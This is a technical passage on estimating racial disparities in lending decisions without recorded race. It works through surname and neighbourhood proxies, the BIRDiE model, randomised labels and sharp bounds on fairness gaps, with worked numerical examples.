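Data of this kind can refute the exclusion restriction, although McCartan and colleagues describe their assumptions as untestable. The same data can never refute conditional independence. A refutation could mean that the surnames affect approval or that the census probabilities are wrong for these applicants, and it doesn't show which. The data also can't confirm the restriction, because a rate of 60% for the third surname would also fit a lender that treats a and b identically within each surname.

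The auditor also needs surnames whose group probabilities differ widely. The estimated gap between groups is the difference in approval rates between the surnames divided by the difference in their group probabilities. An error of 1 point in the difference in approval rates therefore changes the estimated gap by 1.4 points if the probabilities are 90% and 20%, but by 25 points if they are 52% and 48%. Fisher and colleagues recommend checking the condition number of the probability matrix, which measures how sensitive the estimates are to small changes in the approvals. In their mortgage data, it was about 10 with surname and census tract, and about 30 with surname alone.

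### Neighbourhoods are a poor substitute for surnames

The running example has neighbourhoods but no surnames. If the auditor treats neighbourhood as the proxy that matters only through group, the equations are

73 = 0.7 × r_a + 0.3 × r_b

27 = 0.3 × r_a + 0.7 × r_b

The solution is an approval rate of 107.5% for a and −7.5% for b, a gap of 115 points. The share of group a differs by 40 points between the neighbourhoods, so even a lender that approved everyone in a and no one in b would produce a difference of only 40 points between the neighbourhoods' approval rates. The actual difference is 46 points, so neighbourhood must matter other than through group membership. In the example, the lender approves 70% of a in the high-income neighbourhood and 20% in the low-income one.

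The auditor can tell that something is wrong here because the answer is impossible. If the approval rates had been 65% and 35%, the same calculation would have given 87.5% for a and 12.5% for b. That 75-point gap could be just as wrong, but the auditor could not have told from the data.

Surnames within each neighbourhood can solve the problem. Suppose they divide each neighbourhood's applicants into two halves with different group shares, and the exclusion restriction holds for them:

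| | Share of group b | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-income, first set of surnames | 10% | 71% |
| High-income, second set of surnames | 50% | 75% |
| Low-income, first set of surnames | 50% | 25% |
| Low-income, second set of surnames | 90% | 29% |

In both neighbourhoods, the approval rate rises by 4 points as the share of b rises by 40, so b's approval rate is 10 points higher than a's. Extending the lines gives 70% and 80% in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the low-income one. The auditor then averages each group's rates over the places where its members live:

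P(Ŷ = 1 | A = α) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = α, G = g) × P(G = g | A = α)

For group a this is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55%, and for b it is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45%. The auditor has recovered the true disparity of 10 points.

The order of the steps matters. A single regression over all four rows of the table, without separating the neighbourhoods, gives a gap of 52.5 points because it attributes the large difference in approval rates between the two neighbourhoods to group membership.

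### Extending the method to equal opportunity

So far the restriction covers only the decision, but the equal opportunity gap also depends on repayment. The auditor can include repayment by treating it and the decision as a single outcome with four values. McCartan and colleagues suggest combining variables in this way and mention error rates as a possible use.

First, the auditor assumes that among people of the same group and place, surname is unrelated to the combination of decision and true outcome. The same reasoning as before then gives an equation for each of the four combinations:

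P(Ŷ = ŷ, Y = y | S = s, G = g) = Σ P(Ŷ = ŷ, Y = y | A = α, G = g) × P(A = α | S = s, G = g)

Second, the auditor solves each set of equations separately. The probability matrix on the right is the same every time, so the rank condition does not change. In the neighbourhood with two surnames, suppose the records divide as follows:

| | First surname (90% b) | Second surname (20% b) | Solution for a | Solution for b |
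|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 46.8% | 59.4% | 63% | 45% |
| Approved, would default | 5.2% | 6.6% | 7% | 5% |
| Rejected, would repay | 14.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 15% |
| Rejected, would default | 33.8% | 25.4% | 23% | 35% |

Third, the auditor calculates the measures from the last two columns. In group a, 70 of every 100 people would repay, and the lender approves 63 of those 70, a true positive rate of 90%. In group b, the lender approves 45 of the 60 who would repay, a rate of 75%. The equal opportunity gap is therefore 15 points. The true negative rate gap is −11 points, the positive predictive value gap is zero, and the negative predictive value gap is +7 points. If there are several places, the auditor averages the four combinations over places before calculating the rates.

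Running the regression on repayers alone, with the same group probabilities, is slightly wrong because the groups repay at different rates, so their shares among repayers differ from their shares among all applicants. Among repayers with the first surname, the share of b is 54 out of 61, or 88.5%, compared with 90% among all applicants with that surname. The regression on repayers works if the auditor first estimates each group's repayment rate and uses those rates to correct the probabilities.

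The assumption behind these figures is stronger than the one for approvals and is equivalent to two conditions. Among people of the same group and place, repayment must be unrelated to surname, and approval must be unrelated to surname both among those who would repay and among those who would default. Suppose the lender approves half of b's members whatever their surname, but those with the second surname repay more often. The linear estimate of demographic disparity is then correct, but the estimate of the equal opportunity gap may be wrong. An auditor could accept the assumption for a lender's decisions and still doubt it for repayment, which depends on family wealth and many other things that may be related to surname.

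### BIRDiE and the voter file

The linear estimate has a practical defect. Most surnames are rare, so their approval rates are noisy, and in a finite sample the regression can return rates below 0% or above 100% even when the restriction holds. McCartan and colleagues therefore built a statistical model, **Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE)**, which keeps every rate within its limits. (An instrument, in economics, is a variable that is related to an outcome only through some other variable of interest. Here surname is the instrument for race.)

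BIRDiE starts with the BISG probabilities and a guess at each group's approval rate. It uses each person's decision to revise that person's group probabilities by Bayes' rule, then re-estimates the approval rates using the revised probabilities as weights. It repeats these two steps until the estimates converge.

In the two-surname example, the process settles at approval rates of 70% and 50%, which solve the equations. Someone with the first surname initially has a 90% probability of belonging to b. This falls to 0.45 / 0.52, or 87%, after an approval and rises to 0.45 / 0.48, or 94%, after a rejection. Weighting by these revised probabilities gives 70% and 50% again. BIRDiE thus uses the exclusion restriction to correct the probabilities among approved applicants, which the ordinary weighted estimate leaves uncorrected.

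The auditor must also choose how much the rates may vary between places. One version of the model uses the same rates everywhere, which risks the error of the pooled regression above. The saturated version estimates the rates separately for each place, so it has little data on a group where few of its members live. McCartan and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects version between these two, which lets rates differ by place but pulls estimates based on little data towards the general pattern.

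They tested BIRDiE on party registration in the North Carolina voter file, using a random sample of a million voters from October 2022 and race probabilities based on surname and census block:

| | Black–white gap in Democratic registration (points) |
|---|---|
| Truth | 54.6 |
| Weighted estimate | 24.1 |
| Threshold estimate | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, saturated | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, mixed-effects | 48.5 |

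BIRDiE removed about 80% of the weighted estimate's error. With a million voters, chance cannot explain the remaining 6 points, so at least one of the assumptions must be somewhat wrong. Most of the improvement was among Black and white voters, who made up most of the sample. For Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, all the methods had fairly small errors of similar size.

BIRDiE was almost as accurate with people's counties of residence as with their census blocks, although blocks gave better predictions of individual race.

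Another test resembles the equal opportunity calculation, with turnout in place of repayment. McCartan and colleagues estimated party registration by race separately for people who voted in 2020 and people who did not. They measured the error by total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event involving these variables. The error was about 0.05 for BIRDiE, whether they combined party and turnout into one outcome or estimated turnout first, compared with 0.15 for the threshold method and 0.20 for the weighted one. This is encouraging for the derivation above, though people's reasons for voting are quite different from their reasons for repaying a loan.

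### Los Angeles mortgages

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to lending, using 54,248 home-purchase mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023, of which 1,823 came from Black applicants. Black applicants were approved at 86.9% of the rate for white applicants. Because mortgage records contain no names, they drew a surname for each applicant at random from those common in the applicant's racial group, and repeated the exercise 10,000 times.

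The linear estimate had a typical error of 2.2 percentage points in the ratio of Black to white approval rates, compared with 10.6 for the weighted estimate, but the two also used different starting figures for each group's share of the population, which BISG needs. The weighted estimate used the shares among all residents of the area, 45% Hispanic and 28% white. Mortgage applicants are richer than residents in general, and 17% of them were Hispanic and 42% white. For the linear estimate, the researchers took the racial mix of residents within each income band and weighted the bands to match the applicants' incomes, which gave 26% Hispanic and 42% white.

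The fall from 10.6 to 2.2 points therefore came from both a new estimator and a new set of starting shares. The linear estimate, a maximum-likelihood version of it and BIRDiE gave nearly identical results, and all three did better than the weighted and threshold methods. But they were most accurate with the income-adjusted shares, and less accurate with the applicants' actual racial mix. Better inputs should not make a correct method worse, so some of the accuracy probably comes from errors cancelling out.

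The study also cannot show whether real surnames would satisfy the exclusion restriction at a real lender. Its surnames are invented and depend only on race, so they can be related to approval only through race. The study does expose the method to direct effects of place, because the approvals and census tracts are real and Fisher and colleagues ran one regression over the whole area instead of one per tract. All three authors are affiliated with Stratyfy, which sells software to lenders and has a commercial interest in methods of this kind.

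In a separate simulation with five groups and five places, they added a direct effect of one place on approval. An effect of around 30 percentage points was enough to make the linear estimate less accurate than the cruder methods. For lenders whose decisions depend on place, they suggest computing the race probabilities from surname alone. The restriction then has to hold only for surnames, but the estimates vary more from sample to sample.

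### How surnames can break the restriction

The assumption fails most plainly when lenders discriminate by name. Suppose that in the two-surname example, loan officers distrust the first surname and approve applicants who have it 7 points less often, whatever their group, so that their approval rate falls from 52% to 45%. The linear estimate of the gap then rises from 20 points to 30, because it attributes the whole difference between surnames to group. The true gap rises only to 25, because members of a with that surname are also approved less often.

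The better assumption for a lender therefore depends on what its staff can see. Conditional independence is better if loan officers judge files by name and address and never meet the applicants, while the exclusion restriction is better if they meet applicants but ignore their names. Neither assumption holds if an officer responds to both an applicant's appearance and their name.

This assumption can fail even when nobody looks at names, because surnames often indicate national origin within a broad census category. Applicants named Gupta and Nguyen may have different approval rates although both count as Asian. Parents' choices of first names are also related to income and education, so McCartan and colleagues warn that adding first names can undermine the assumption while improving the race predictions.

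To handle national origin, McCartan and colleagues sort surnames into classes, such as East Asian or South Asian, and assume only that surnames make no difference within a class. They state the rank condition for all surnames together, but the auditor solves a separate set of equations for each class, so each class needs enough surnames with different group probabilities. If nearly everyone with a surname in the South Asian class is Asian, the data for that class provide little information about the few members of other groups who have such surnames.

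In the North Carolina data, surnames were sorted into nine classes using the 1930 census and other lists of names. Among voters of the same race and county, party registration differed between classes. People with old Anglo-American surnames, for instance, were more likely to be Republicans. Strictly speaking, then, the restriction is false for these voters. But the correlations were mostly around 0.01, and allowing for the classes changed the estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 at most.

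Another remedy is to use finer groups from the start. The census publishes no table of surnames for Chinese or Korean Americans, but Chasalow and colleagues show how to compute probabilities for such groups from lists of typical names, which a language model can generate. An auditor can use these probabilities in BIRDiE. Where the census gives only the total Asian population of an area, their method requires that no one has a name on another subgroup's list. That is more plausible for Chinese and Japanese surnames than, for example, for English and Irish ones.

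Marriage is harder to deal with because most married women in the United States take their husband's surname, so an Asian woman who marries a white man often acquires a surname that suggests she is white. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, examined voter files from six southern states that record race. About 13% of Asian women shared the surname of a partner of another race. Among members of the two main parties in the three states that record party, 35% of Asian women with white partners were Democrats, compared with 52% of those with Asian partners. Surname was therefore related to party among Asian women, which violates the exclusion restriction.

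For the weighted estimate, Dasanaike derives the resulting error in a group's average outcome among women:

m × (1 − m) × (p_o − p_m) × δ / [m × p_m + (1 − m) × p_o]

Here m is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband from another group. The average probability of belonging to their own group is p_m for these women and p_o for the group's other women, and δ is the average outcome of the other women minus that of the women with such surnames. The error is zero if no women in the group have such surnames, if the two sets of women have the same average probability, or if they have the same average outcome. For Asian women's Democratic registration, the formula predicts an error of 1.6 points.

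BIRDiE still overestimated the difference between Asian women's and Asian men's Democratic registration, putting it at 9.4 points when the true figure was 5.2. Replacing a woman's married surname with her maiden name, where her middle name revealed it, reduced the error from 4.2 points to 2.8. Ignoring the surnames of the remaining women who shared one with a partner reduced the error further, to 1.2. But this second change made the estimated difference in turnout between Black women and Black men less accurate, because it discarded surnames that carried useful information about race.

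The errors matter most for comparisons between men and women of the same race, and for small groups whose members often marry outside the group. They matter less when an auditor compares all Black applicants with all white applicants.

### Labels randomised on purpose

An auditor can guarantee the exclusion restriction for one kind of proxy. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) considers asking people for their group but randomising the answers. A device records each person's true group with a known probability, say 75%, and the other group otherwise. This protects privacy because no one who reads the file can be sure of any person's group.

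The recorded label is a proxy for group, and the auditor knows its error rates exactly because the auditor chose them. The device takes no account of whether the person would repay. If the lender's model does not use the recorded label, then among people of the same true group, the label is unrelated to both the decision and the true outcome. The stronger restriction, which the equal opportunity gap requires, therefore also holds.

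Suppose there are 500 applicants from each group, and the lender approves 350 from a and 250 from b. On average, the records will show 500 applicants with each label, 325 approvals among those labelled a and 275 among those labelled b. An auditor who took the labels at face value would report approval rates of 65% and 55%, half the true gap of 20 points. But the auditor can solve for the true numbers of approvals, x_a and x_b:

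325 = 0.75 × x_a + 0.25 × x_b

275 = 0.25 × x_a + 0.75 × x_b

The solution is 350 and 250. The same equations recover the number of repayers and the number of approved repayers in each group, which together give the true positive rates. With more than two groups, the auditor inverts a larger matrix of error rates. Mozannar and colleagues show that this works for equalized odds, demographic parity and equal predictive values. They also prove that each of these properties holds exactly for the true groups if and only if it does for the randomised labels. With unlimited data, an auditor who only wants to know whether a gap is zero could therefore skip the equations.

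These results fail if the model uses the recorded label. Two members of b with different labels could then receive different decisions, and a model could satisfy equalized odds for the labels while violating it for the true groups.

Protecting privacy this way requires a larger sample. In the example, the auditor doubles the gap between the labels to get the true gap. This also doubles the sampling error, so the auditor needs four times as many applicants for the same precision. If the device recorded the true group only 55% of the time, the auditor would have to multiply the gap by ten and would need a hundred times as many applicants. The error limit that Mozannar and colleagues prove for equalized odds also grows quickly as any combination of group and true outcome becomes rarer, such as defaulters in a small minority.

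The scheme also depends on people answering truthfully, since otherwise the auditor no longer knows the error rates. Mozannar and colleagues leave aside whether it would be legal. An American car lender that may not ask applicants their race cannot assume that it may ask for a randomised answer, although the exception for lenders that test their own compliance might allow it.

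## The range of demographic disparities that fit the data

An auditor who accepts neither conditional independence nor the exclusion restriction can still calculate the lowest and highest demographic disparities that fit the two datasets. In the running example, these are −14 and +94 points. This range includes both the true disparity of 10 points and zero.

### From overlapping shares to a disparity

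In the high-income neighbourhood, as shown earlier, between 43 and 70 of the approved applicants belong to group a. The lower limit arises because 70 members of a and 73 approvals add up to 143 but there are only 100 applicants, and the upper limit because the overlap cannot be larger than the smaller set. The same reasoning applies to any proxy value z:

max(0, P(A = a | Z = z) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) − 1) ≤ P(A = a, Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) ≤ min(P(A = a | Z = z), P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z))

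This is the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality. (The Duncan–Davis bounds apply the same reasoning to all the applicants as one pool.) The auditor evaluates both sides in each neighbourhood, then averages over neighbourhoods:

| | High-income | Low-income | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belong to a | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Approved | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Both, at least | 43% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Both, at most | 70% | 27% | 48.5% |

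Group a makes up half of all applicants, so its approval rate is between 21.5% / 0.5 = 43% and 48.5% / 0.5 = 97%. Group b receives the remaining approvals, so its rate is 57% when a's is 43%, and 3% when a's is 97%. The disparity, a's rate minus b's, is therefore between −14 and +94 percentage points.

For any lender, let L and U be the averages of the left and right sides of the inequality over all applicants, and let q be the overall approval rate. The sharp bounds are

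L / P(A = a) − (q − L) / P(A = b) and U / P(A = a) − (q − U) / P(A = b)

Kallus and colleagues state the same result in terms of weights in their Proposition 7. The weighted estimate counts each approved applicant from the high-income neighbourhood as 70% a. The true share of a among those 73 people could be anything from 59% (43 of 73) to 96% (70 of 73), and among approved applicants from the low-income neighbourhood it could be anything from 0% to 100%. The auditor gets the bounds by using the most extreme of these shares as the weights.

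The selection-rate ratio can be anywhere from 0.03 to 1.33, so the auditor cannot tell whether the lender meets the four-fifths rule of thumb.

### Why both ends are possible

A calculation like this could give a range that is too wide, if the extremes for different neighbourhoods or different groups could not occur together. Here they can:

| | Lowest disparity | Highest disparity |
|---|---|---|
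| High-income, approved from a | 43 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| High-income, approved from b | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Low-income, approved from a | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Low-income, approved from b | 27 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Demographic disparity | −14 points | +94 points |

Both populations match the data on the number of approvals and the number of people from each group in each neighbourhood. Since neither neighbourhood restricts the other, both can be at their extremes at once. Because the number of approvals is fixed, the population with the fewest approvals for a also has the most for b. Swapping labels a few at a time turns one population into the other, passing through every disparity in between.

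The data are equally likely under every disparity in the range, so they give no reason to prefer the midpoint, 40 points, as a best guess. The midpoint also depends on whether the auditor expresses the disparity as a difference or a ratio of selection rates. The midpoint of the possible ratios is 0.68, which in this example corresponds to a difference of 19 points instead of 40.

An auditor might instead treat every way of assigning the labels within a neighbourhood as equally likely, which is the conditional independence assumption. In a large population, almost all of these assignments give a disparity close to 18.4 points, the same as the weighted estimate.

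### What makes the range narrower

Since the gap between the two sides of the inequality is the smallest of four shares (group a, group b, approvals and rejections), the width of the range of disparities is

E[min(P(A = a | Z), P(A = b | Z), P(Ŷ = 1 | Z), P(Ŷ = 0 | Z))] / [P(A = a) × P(A = b)]

In both neighbourhoods of the example the smallest share is 27%, so the width is 0.27 / 0.25, or 108 points.

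A proxy that predicts group reduces the first or second share. If group a made up 95% of the high-income neighbourhood and 5% of the low-income one, with the same approval rates as before, the smallest share in each neighbourhood would be 5%. The disparity would then be between 36 and 56 points, so the auditor could be sure that the lender approves group a more often.

Real proxies usually narrow the range less. Using the previous section's two sets of surnames in each neighbourhood shrinks it from 108 points to 70, running from −14 to +56. The same data gave a disparity of exactly 10 points under the exclusion restriction, so nearly all the precision of that estimate came from the assumption.

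A proxy that predicts the decision works just as well, because it reduces the third or fourth share. This is why the lender that approved 98 of the high-income applicants and 2 of the low-income ones had a range of only 36 to 44 points. For each proxy value, only the smallest of the four shares affects the width of the range, so better information about group barely narrows it for applicants whose decisions the auditor can already predict almost perfectly.

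Disparities are harder to pin down for small groups because a group's size is the denominator of its approval rate. Suppose that in every neighbourhood, b makes up 5% of applicants and the lender approves 73% of all applicants. The auditor can predict each person's group with 95% accuracy by always guessing a, yet the disparity could be anything from −28 to +77 points. High overall accuracy therefore does not show that the proxies can identify members of a small group, which they must do to narrow this range.

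Adding a correctly measured proxy can make the weighted estimate worse, but it cannot widen the range of disparities that fit the data, because every population that fits the data with the added proxy also fits the data without it.

### Assuming that similar people are similar

Some proxies, such as income, have a natural order. An auditor may doubt that nearly all approved applicants earning $50,000 belong to group a while nearly all those earning $51,000 belong to group b. Kallus and colleagues formalize this as a **smoothness assumption**. Among people with the same decision, each group's share may change between two proxy values by at most an amount that depends on how far apart the values are.

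Suppose two neighbouring income bands have 100 applicants each, and the lender approves 50 in each band. Group a makes up 60 of the applicants in the first band and 50 in the second. Without further assumptions, group a could have between 10 and 50 approvals in the first band and between 0 and 50 in the second, so the disparity could be anywhere from −91 to +91 percentage points.

Now the auditor assumes that group a's share differs by at most 10 percentage points between the bands, both among approved applicants and among rejected ones. Group a must then have exactly five more approvals in the first band than in the second. This rules out the two extreme populations, and the range shrinks to between −81 and +81 points.

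The improvement is small because smoothness rules out abrupt changes between similar applicants but allows large disparities. A lender that strongly favours group a at every income level easily satisfies the smoothness assumption.

The auditor cannot confirm the assumption, because neither dataset shows which approved applicants belong to a, but can rule out a limit that is too strict. In this example, the share of a among all applicants falls by 10 points from one band to the next. The share must therefore fall by at least 10 points among either the approved or the rejected applicants, which rules out a limit of 8 points. The data are consistent with a limit of 10 points and with every looser limit, and do not show which is right.

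### Adding sampling error

So far, we have assumed that the auditor knows every share exactly. With a finite sample, each end of the range is an estimate with its own margin of error. The 95% confidence interval of Kallus and colleagues runs from one margin below the estimated lower end to one margin above the estimated upper end. In large samples, it contains the whole true range at least 95% of the time. If the standard error of each end were 1 point, the interval in the running example would run from about −16 to +96. With four times as many records, it would run from −15 to +95.

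The usual formulas for margins of error can fail because the bounds contain a minimum and a maximum. Suppose that exactly 70% of applicants in a neighbourhood belong to group a and that the lender's long-run approval rate there is also 70%. One sample might have an approval rate of 66% and another 74%. The smaller of the group's share and the approval rate is then 66% in the first sample and 70% in the second, an average of 68% when the true value is 70%. The maximum tends to be too high for the same reason, so a range calculated this way tends to be too narrow. The confidence interval is valid only if the two quantities being compared are rarely this close.

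With many surnames and addresses, the auditor also needs a statistical model to estimate the approval rate for each combination, and the model's errors carry over into the bounds. Kallus and colleagues add terms that cancel most of this error. Roughly, the model then determines only which share is smaller, and the count comes from the actual records. The researchers also fit the model on one part of the data and apply it to another, so that it cannot have memorised the records it is applied to.

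### Several groups at once

With more than two groups, an auditor could calculate a separate range for each pair, but this would lose information because the groups share a fixed number of approvals. Suppose a neighbourhood has 50 white, 25 Black and 25 Asian applicants, and the lender approves 50 of the 100. The white–Black gap could be 100 percentage points and the white–Asian gap could be zero, but not both at once, because the lender would have to approve all 75 white and Asian applicants.

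Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate which combinations of gaps can occur together. They use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the shares of each group among approved and rejected applicants at each proxy value. These shares cannot be negative and must add up to the recorded totals. Smoothness limits are also linear, so the auditor can add them as further constraints.

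Each run of the program finds how far the set extends in one direction, for example the largest possible sum of the white–Black and white–Asian gaps. After many runs in different directions, the auditor can draw the outline of the set. Kallus and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true outline as the samples grow, if the proxies take a limited number of values. They leave confidence intervals for these joint sets to later research.

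### Mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012

Kallus and colleagues applied these methods to the 14,903 mortgage applications introduced earlier, using county, income or both as proxies. The applications were a random 0.1% sample of a larger set of records, and the researchers used the full set as the auxiliary dataset.

Comparing each racial group with the other two combined always gave a wide range that contained both the true disparity and zero. The margins of error were small compared with the widths of these ranges, so a larger sample would have helped little.

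When the white–Black and white–Asian gaps were calculated jointly, income alone gave the largest set of possible gaps, and adding income to county hardly reduced the set that county gave alone. This fits the width formula, since none of the proxies predicted approvals well and income added little information about race.

The smoothness assumption reduced the set for income and implied that white applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate. The size of that gap remained very uncertain, as did the direction of the white–Asian gap. Kallus and colleagues used the lowest smoothness limit consistent with the data, which gives the smallest set this kind of assumption can produce. An auditor who allowed somewhat sharper changes might be unable to draw the same conclusion about white and Black applicants.

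The ranges might have been narrower with BISG probabilities, but the records lack the surnames needed to calculate them. The test was easier than usual in another respect, because both datasets described the same population, whereas a lender's applicants usually differ from the census population.

### Are such wide bounds any use to a regulator?

A regulator deciding whether to act cannot tell from a range that includes zero which group is worse off. Better proxies may not solve this problem. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) tested the bounds on voter files from six southern states, using first names, surnames and small census areas as proxies for race. It treated a model's prediction of whether each person had voted in 2016 as the decision, and compared Black voters with other voters. With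 150,000 voters per state, the ranges always contained the true disparity but consistently stretched from about −50 to +50 percentage points. Sampling error accounted for little of this width.

Elzayn and colleagues also tried a version of the estimator that Kallus and colleagues used for the mortgage data. This estimator treats the race probabilities as exactly known. In their implementation, it rarely captured the true demographic disparity, perhaps partly because their probabilities tended to be too high for Black voters. Sharp bounds are only guaranteed to contain the truth if the probabilities used to compute them are correct.

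Kallus and colleagues reply that large ranges "are not meaningless", because they show when the data are too poor to support a conclusion. A wide range can also lie entirely on one side of zero. This reply is a convincing criticism of single estimates. The weighted estimate that McCartan and colleagues tested on a million North Carolina voters would have had a tiny margin of error, yet it was less than half the true gap and would have misled a regulator who relied on it. Xin and colleagues, who found that regressions on guessed race tend to understate disparities, also list bounds among the possible alternatives.

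If the range includes zero, as −14 to +94 does, a plaintiff cannot use it to prove a disparity and a lender cannot use it to rule one out. A regulator still has to decide what to do with such a result.

The bounds are more useful for decisions about data and models. An auditor can compare how wide the bounds would be with different proxies and pay only for the proxies that narrow them. A developer can also try to improve the worst case without knowing anyone's group. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) does this for two related properties, which require a model's predictions to be accurate on average, or well calibrated, within every group. It derives upper limits on how badly a model could violate these properties and shows that adjusting the model's predictions across proxy groups lowers those limits.

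A regulator can also ask what each value in the range would imply about the lender. The error formula for the weighted estimate gives a true disparity in the running example of 18.4 points plus 0.84 times the average approval gap between neighbours from a and b. The disparity could be +94 only if approval rates for members of a were on average 90 points higher than for their neighbours from b, and it could be zero only if they were on average 22 points lower.

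Someone who knows the lender may be able to rule out such values. If the gap between neighbours is at most 20 points in either direction, the overall disparity lies between 2 and 35 points, a range that includes the true disparity and excludes zero. The two datasets cannot confirm this limit on the gap, but it is a much weaker assumption than conditional independence, which sets the gap to exactly zero. Both sides in a dispute can also understand it as a claim about the lender's conduct and bring evidence about it, such as a sample of loan files where the applicants' race is known.

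## The range of equal opportunity and predictive value gaps that fit the data

Neither dataset shows how many members of each group would repay, so the denominator of a true positive rate is as uncertain as its numerator. In the running example, the equal opportunity gap can therefore be anything from −56 to +100 points, a wider range than the −14 to +94 points for demographic disparity.

### The lowest and highest true positive rates

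A group's true positive rate rises with its approved repayers and falls with its rejected ones. It is therefore lowest when the group has as few approved repayers and as many rejected repayers as the data allow. Kallus and colleagues derive their Proposition 8 from this observation. The Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality, applied to one combination of decision and outcome at a time, gives the limits for group a:

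| | Approved repayers in a | Rejected repayers in a |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 35 to 65 | 0 to 15 |
| Low-income | 0 to 20 | 0 to 30 |
| Both | 35 to 85 | 0 to 45 |

Group a's true positive rate is lowest when it has 35 approved repayers and all 45 rejected ones, which gives 35 / (35 + 45), or 44%. Group b then has the other 50 approved repayers and no rejected ones, so its rate is 100% and the gap is −56 points. At the other extreme, a has all 85 approved repayers and b has all 45 rejected ones, so the gap is +100 points.

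For any lender, let L₁ and U₁ be the lowest and highest possible shares of all applicants who are approved repayers from a, and L₀ and U₀ the same limits for rejected repayers from a. Let q₁ and q₀ be the overall shares of approved and rejected repayers. The sharp bounds on the equal opportunity gap are

L₁ / (L₁ + U₀) − (q₁ − L₁) / (q₁ − L₁ + q₀ − U₀)

and

U₁ / (U₁ + L₀) − (q₁ − U₁) / (q₁ − U₁ + q₀ − L₀)

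These bounds would be too wide if a could not have the fewest approved repayers and the most rejected repayers at the same time. To see that it can, suppose the auditor hands out the a labels in each neighbourhood in a fixed order: first to rejected repayers, then to defaulters, and to approved repayers only if any labels are left. In the high-income neighbourhood, the 70 labels go to 15 rejected repayers, 20 defaulters and 35 approved repayers. In the low-income one, all 30 go to rejected repayers. This order achieves both limits at once, and the reverse order gives the highest gap. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the people from a, then those from b:

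| | Total | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income: approved, would repay | 65 | 35 and 30 | 65 and 0 |
| High-income: rejected, would repay | 15 | 15 and 0 | 0 and 15 |
| High-income: would default | 20 | 20 and 0 | 5 and 15 |
| Low-income: approved, would repay | 20 | 0 and 20 | 20 and 0 |
| Low-income: rejected, would repay | 30 | 30 and 0 | 0 and 30 |
| Low-income: would default | 50 | 0 and 50 | 10 and 40 |
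| Equal opportunity gap | | −56 points | +100 points |

Both populations match the census tables, with 70 members of group a in the high-income neighbourhood and 30 in the low-income one. Gradual relabelling again produces every gap in between.

### Predictive values

Swapping decision and outcome gives the bounds for the positive predictive value gap. The numerator is still the group's approved repayers, but the denominator adds its approved defaulters instead of its rejected repayers. Group a has between 35 and 85 of the approved repayers and between 0 and 15 of the approved defaulters. The gap is lowest, at −30 points, if 35 of a's 50 approved members would repay (70%) and all 50 of b's would. It is highest, at +100 points, if all 85 of a's approved members would repay and b's only approved members are the 15 defaulters.

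Some population that fits the data has the lowest gap, and another has the highest. To get the lowest gap, we assign the a labels first to approved defaulters, then to rejected applicants, and last to approved repayers. In the high-income neighbourhood, 8 labels go to approved defaulters, 27 to rejected applicants and 35 to approved repayers. In the low-income neighbourhood, 7 go to approved defaulters and the other 23 to rejected applicants. Reversing the order again gives the highest gap.

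The same method gives the other two ranges:

| Gap (a minus b, in points) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity gap | −56 | +100 |
| True negative rate gap | −100 | +54 |
| Positive predictive value gap | −30 | +100 |
| Negative predictive value gap | −100 | +78 |

All four ranges include zero. Without the census tables, each would run from −100 to +100, so the tables rule out only some of the more extreme values in one direction. The lower limit of −30 also depends heavily on the lender's record. Only 15 of the 100 approved applicants defaulted, so group a's repayment rate cannot be very low.

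A better proxy helps more with some measures than with others. If group a made up 95% of the high-income neighbourhood and 5% of the low-income one, with the same decisions and outcomes, the equal opportunity gap would lie between +25 and +57.5 points, so the auditor could be sure that creditworthy members of a are more likely to get a loan. But the positive predictive value gap would lie between −10 and +40 points, so the auditor still could not tell which group's approved members repay more often.

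### Why equalized odds needs joint bounds

If an auditor checks equalized odds by combining the separate ranges of the equal opportunity and true negative rate gaps, the result includes many impossible pairs of values. The true negative rate gap is lowest if the a labels go first to approved defaulters, then to repayers, and last to rejected defaulters. The equal opportunity gap is lowest if they go first to rejected repayers, then to defaulters, and last to approved repayers. Because the number of labels is limited, the auditor usually cannot follow both orders.

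In the running example, only one split of the repayers gives an equal opportunity gap of −56 points. Under that split, group a's defaulters are the 20 in the high-income neighbourhood, of whom the lender rejects 12, and group b's are the 50 in the low-income neighbourhood, of whom it rejects 43. The true negative rates are 60% and 86%, so the true negative rate gap must be −26 points. When the equal opportunity gap is unknown, the true negative rate gap could be anything from −100 to +54 points. If the equal opportunity gap is +100 points, the true negative rate gap must lie between −75 and +27 points.

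Joint bounds can also detect a violation that separate ranges miss. Take the lender that approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and no one in the low-income one, and suppose that 70% of applicants in the first and 50% in the second would repay. The equal opportunity gap can be anything from −3 to +100 points, and the true negative rate gap anything from −100 to +60. Both ranges contain zero, yet this lender cannot satisfy equalized odds. It approves 58% of all repayers (70 of 120) and 38% of all defaulters (30 of 80). Under equalized odds, both groups would have these rates, so each group's overall approval rate would lie between 38% and 58%. But the lender approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b. If the two true positive rates were equal, the true negative rates would have to differ by about 96 points.

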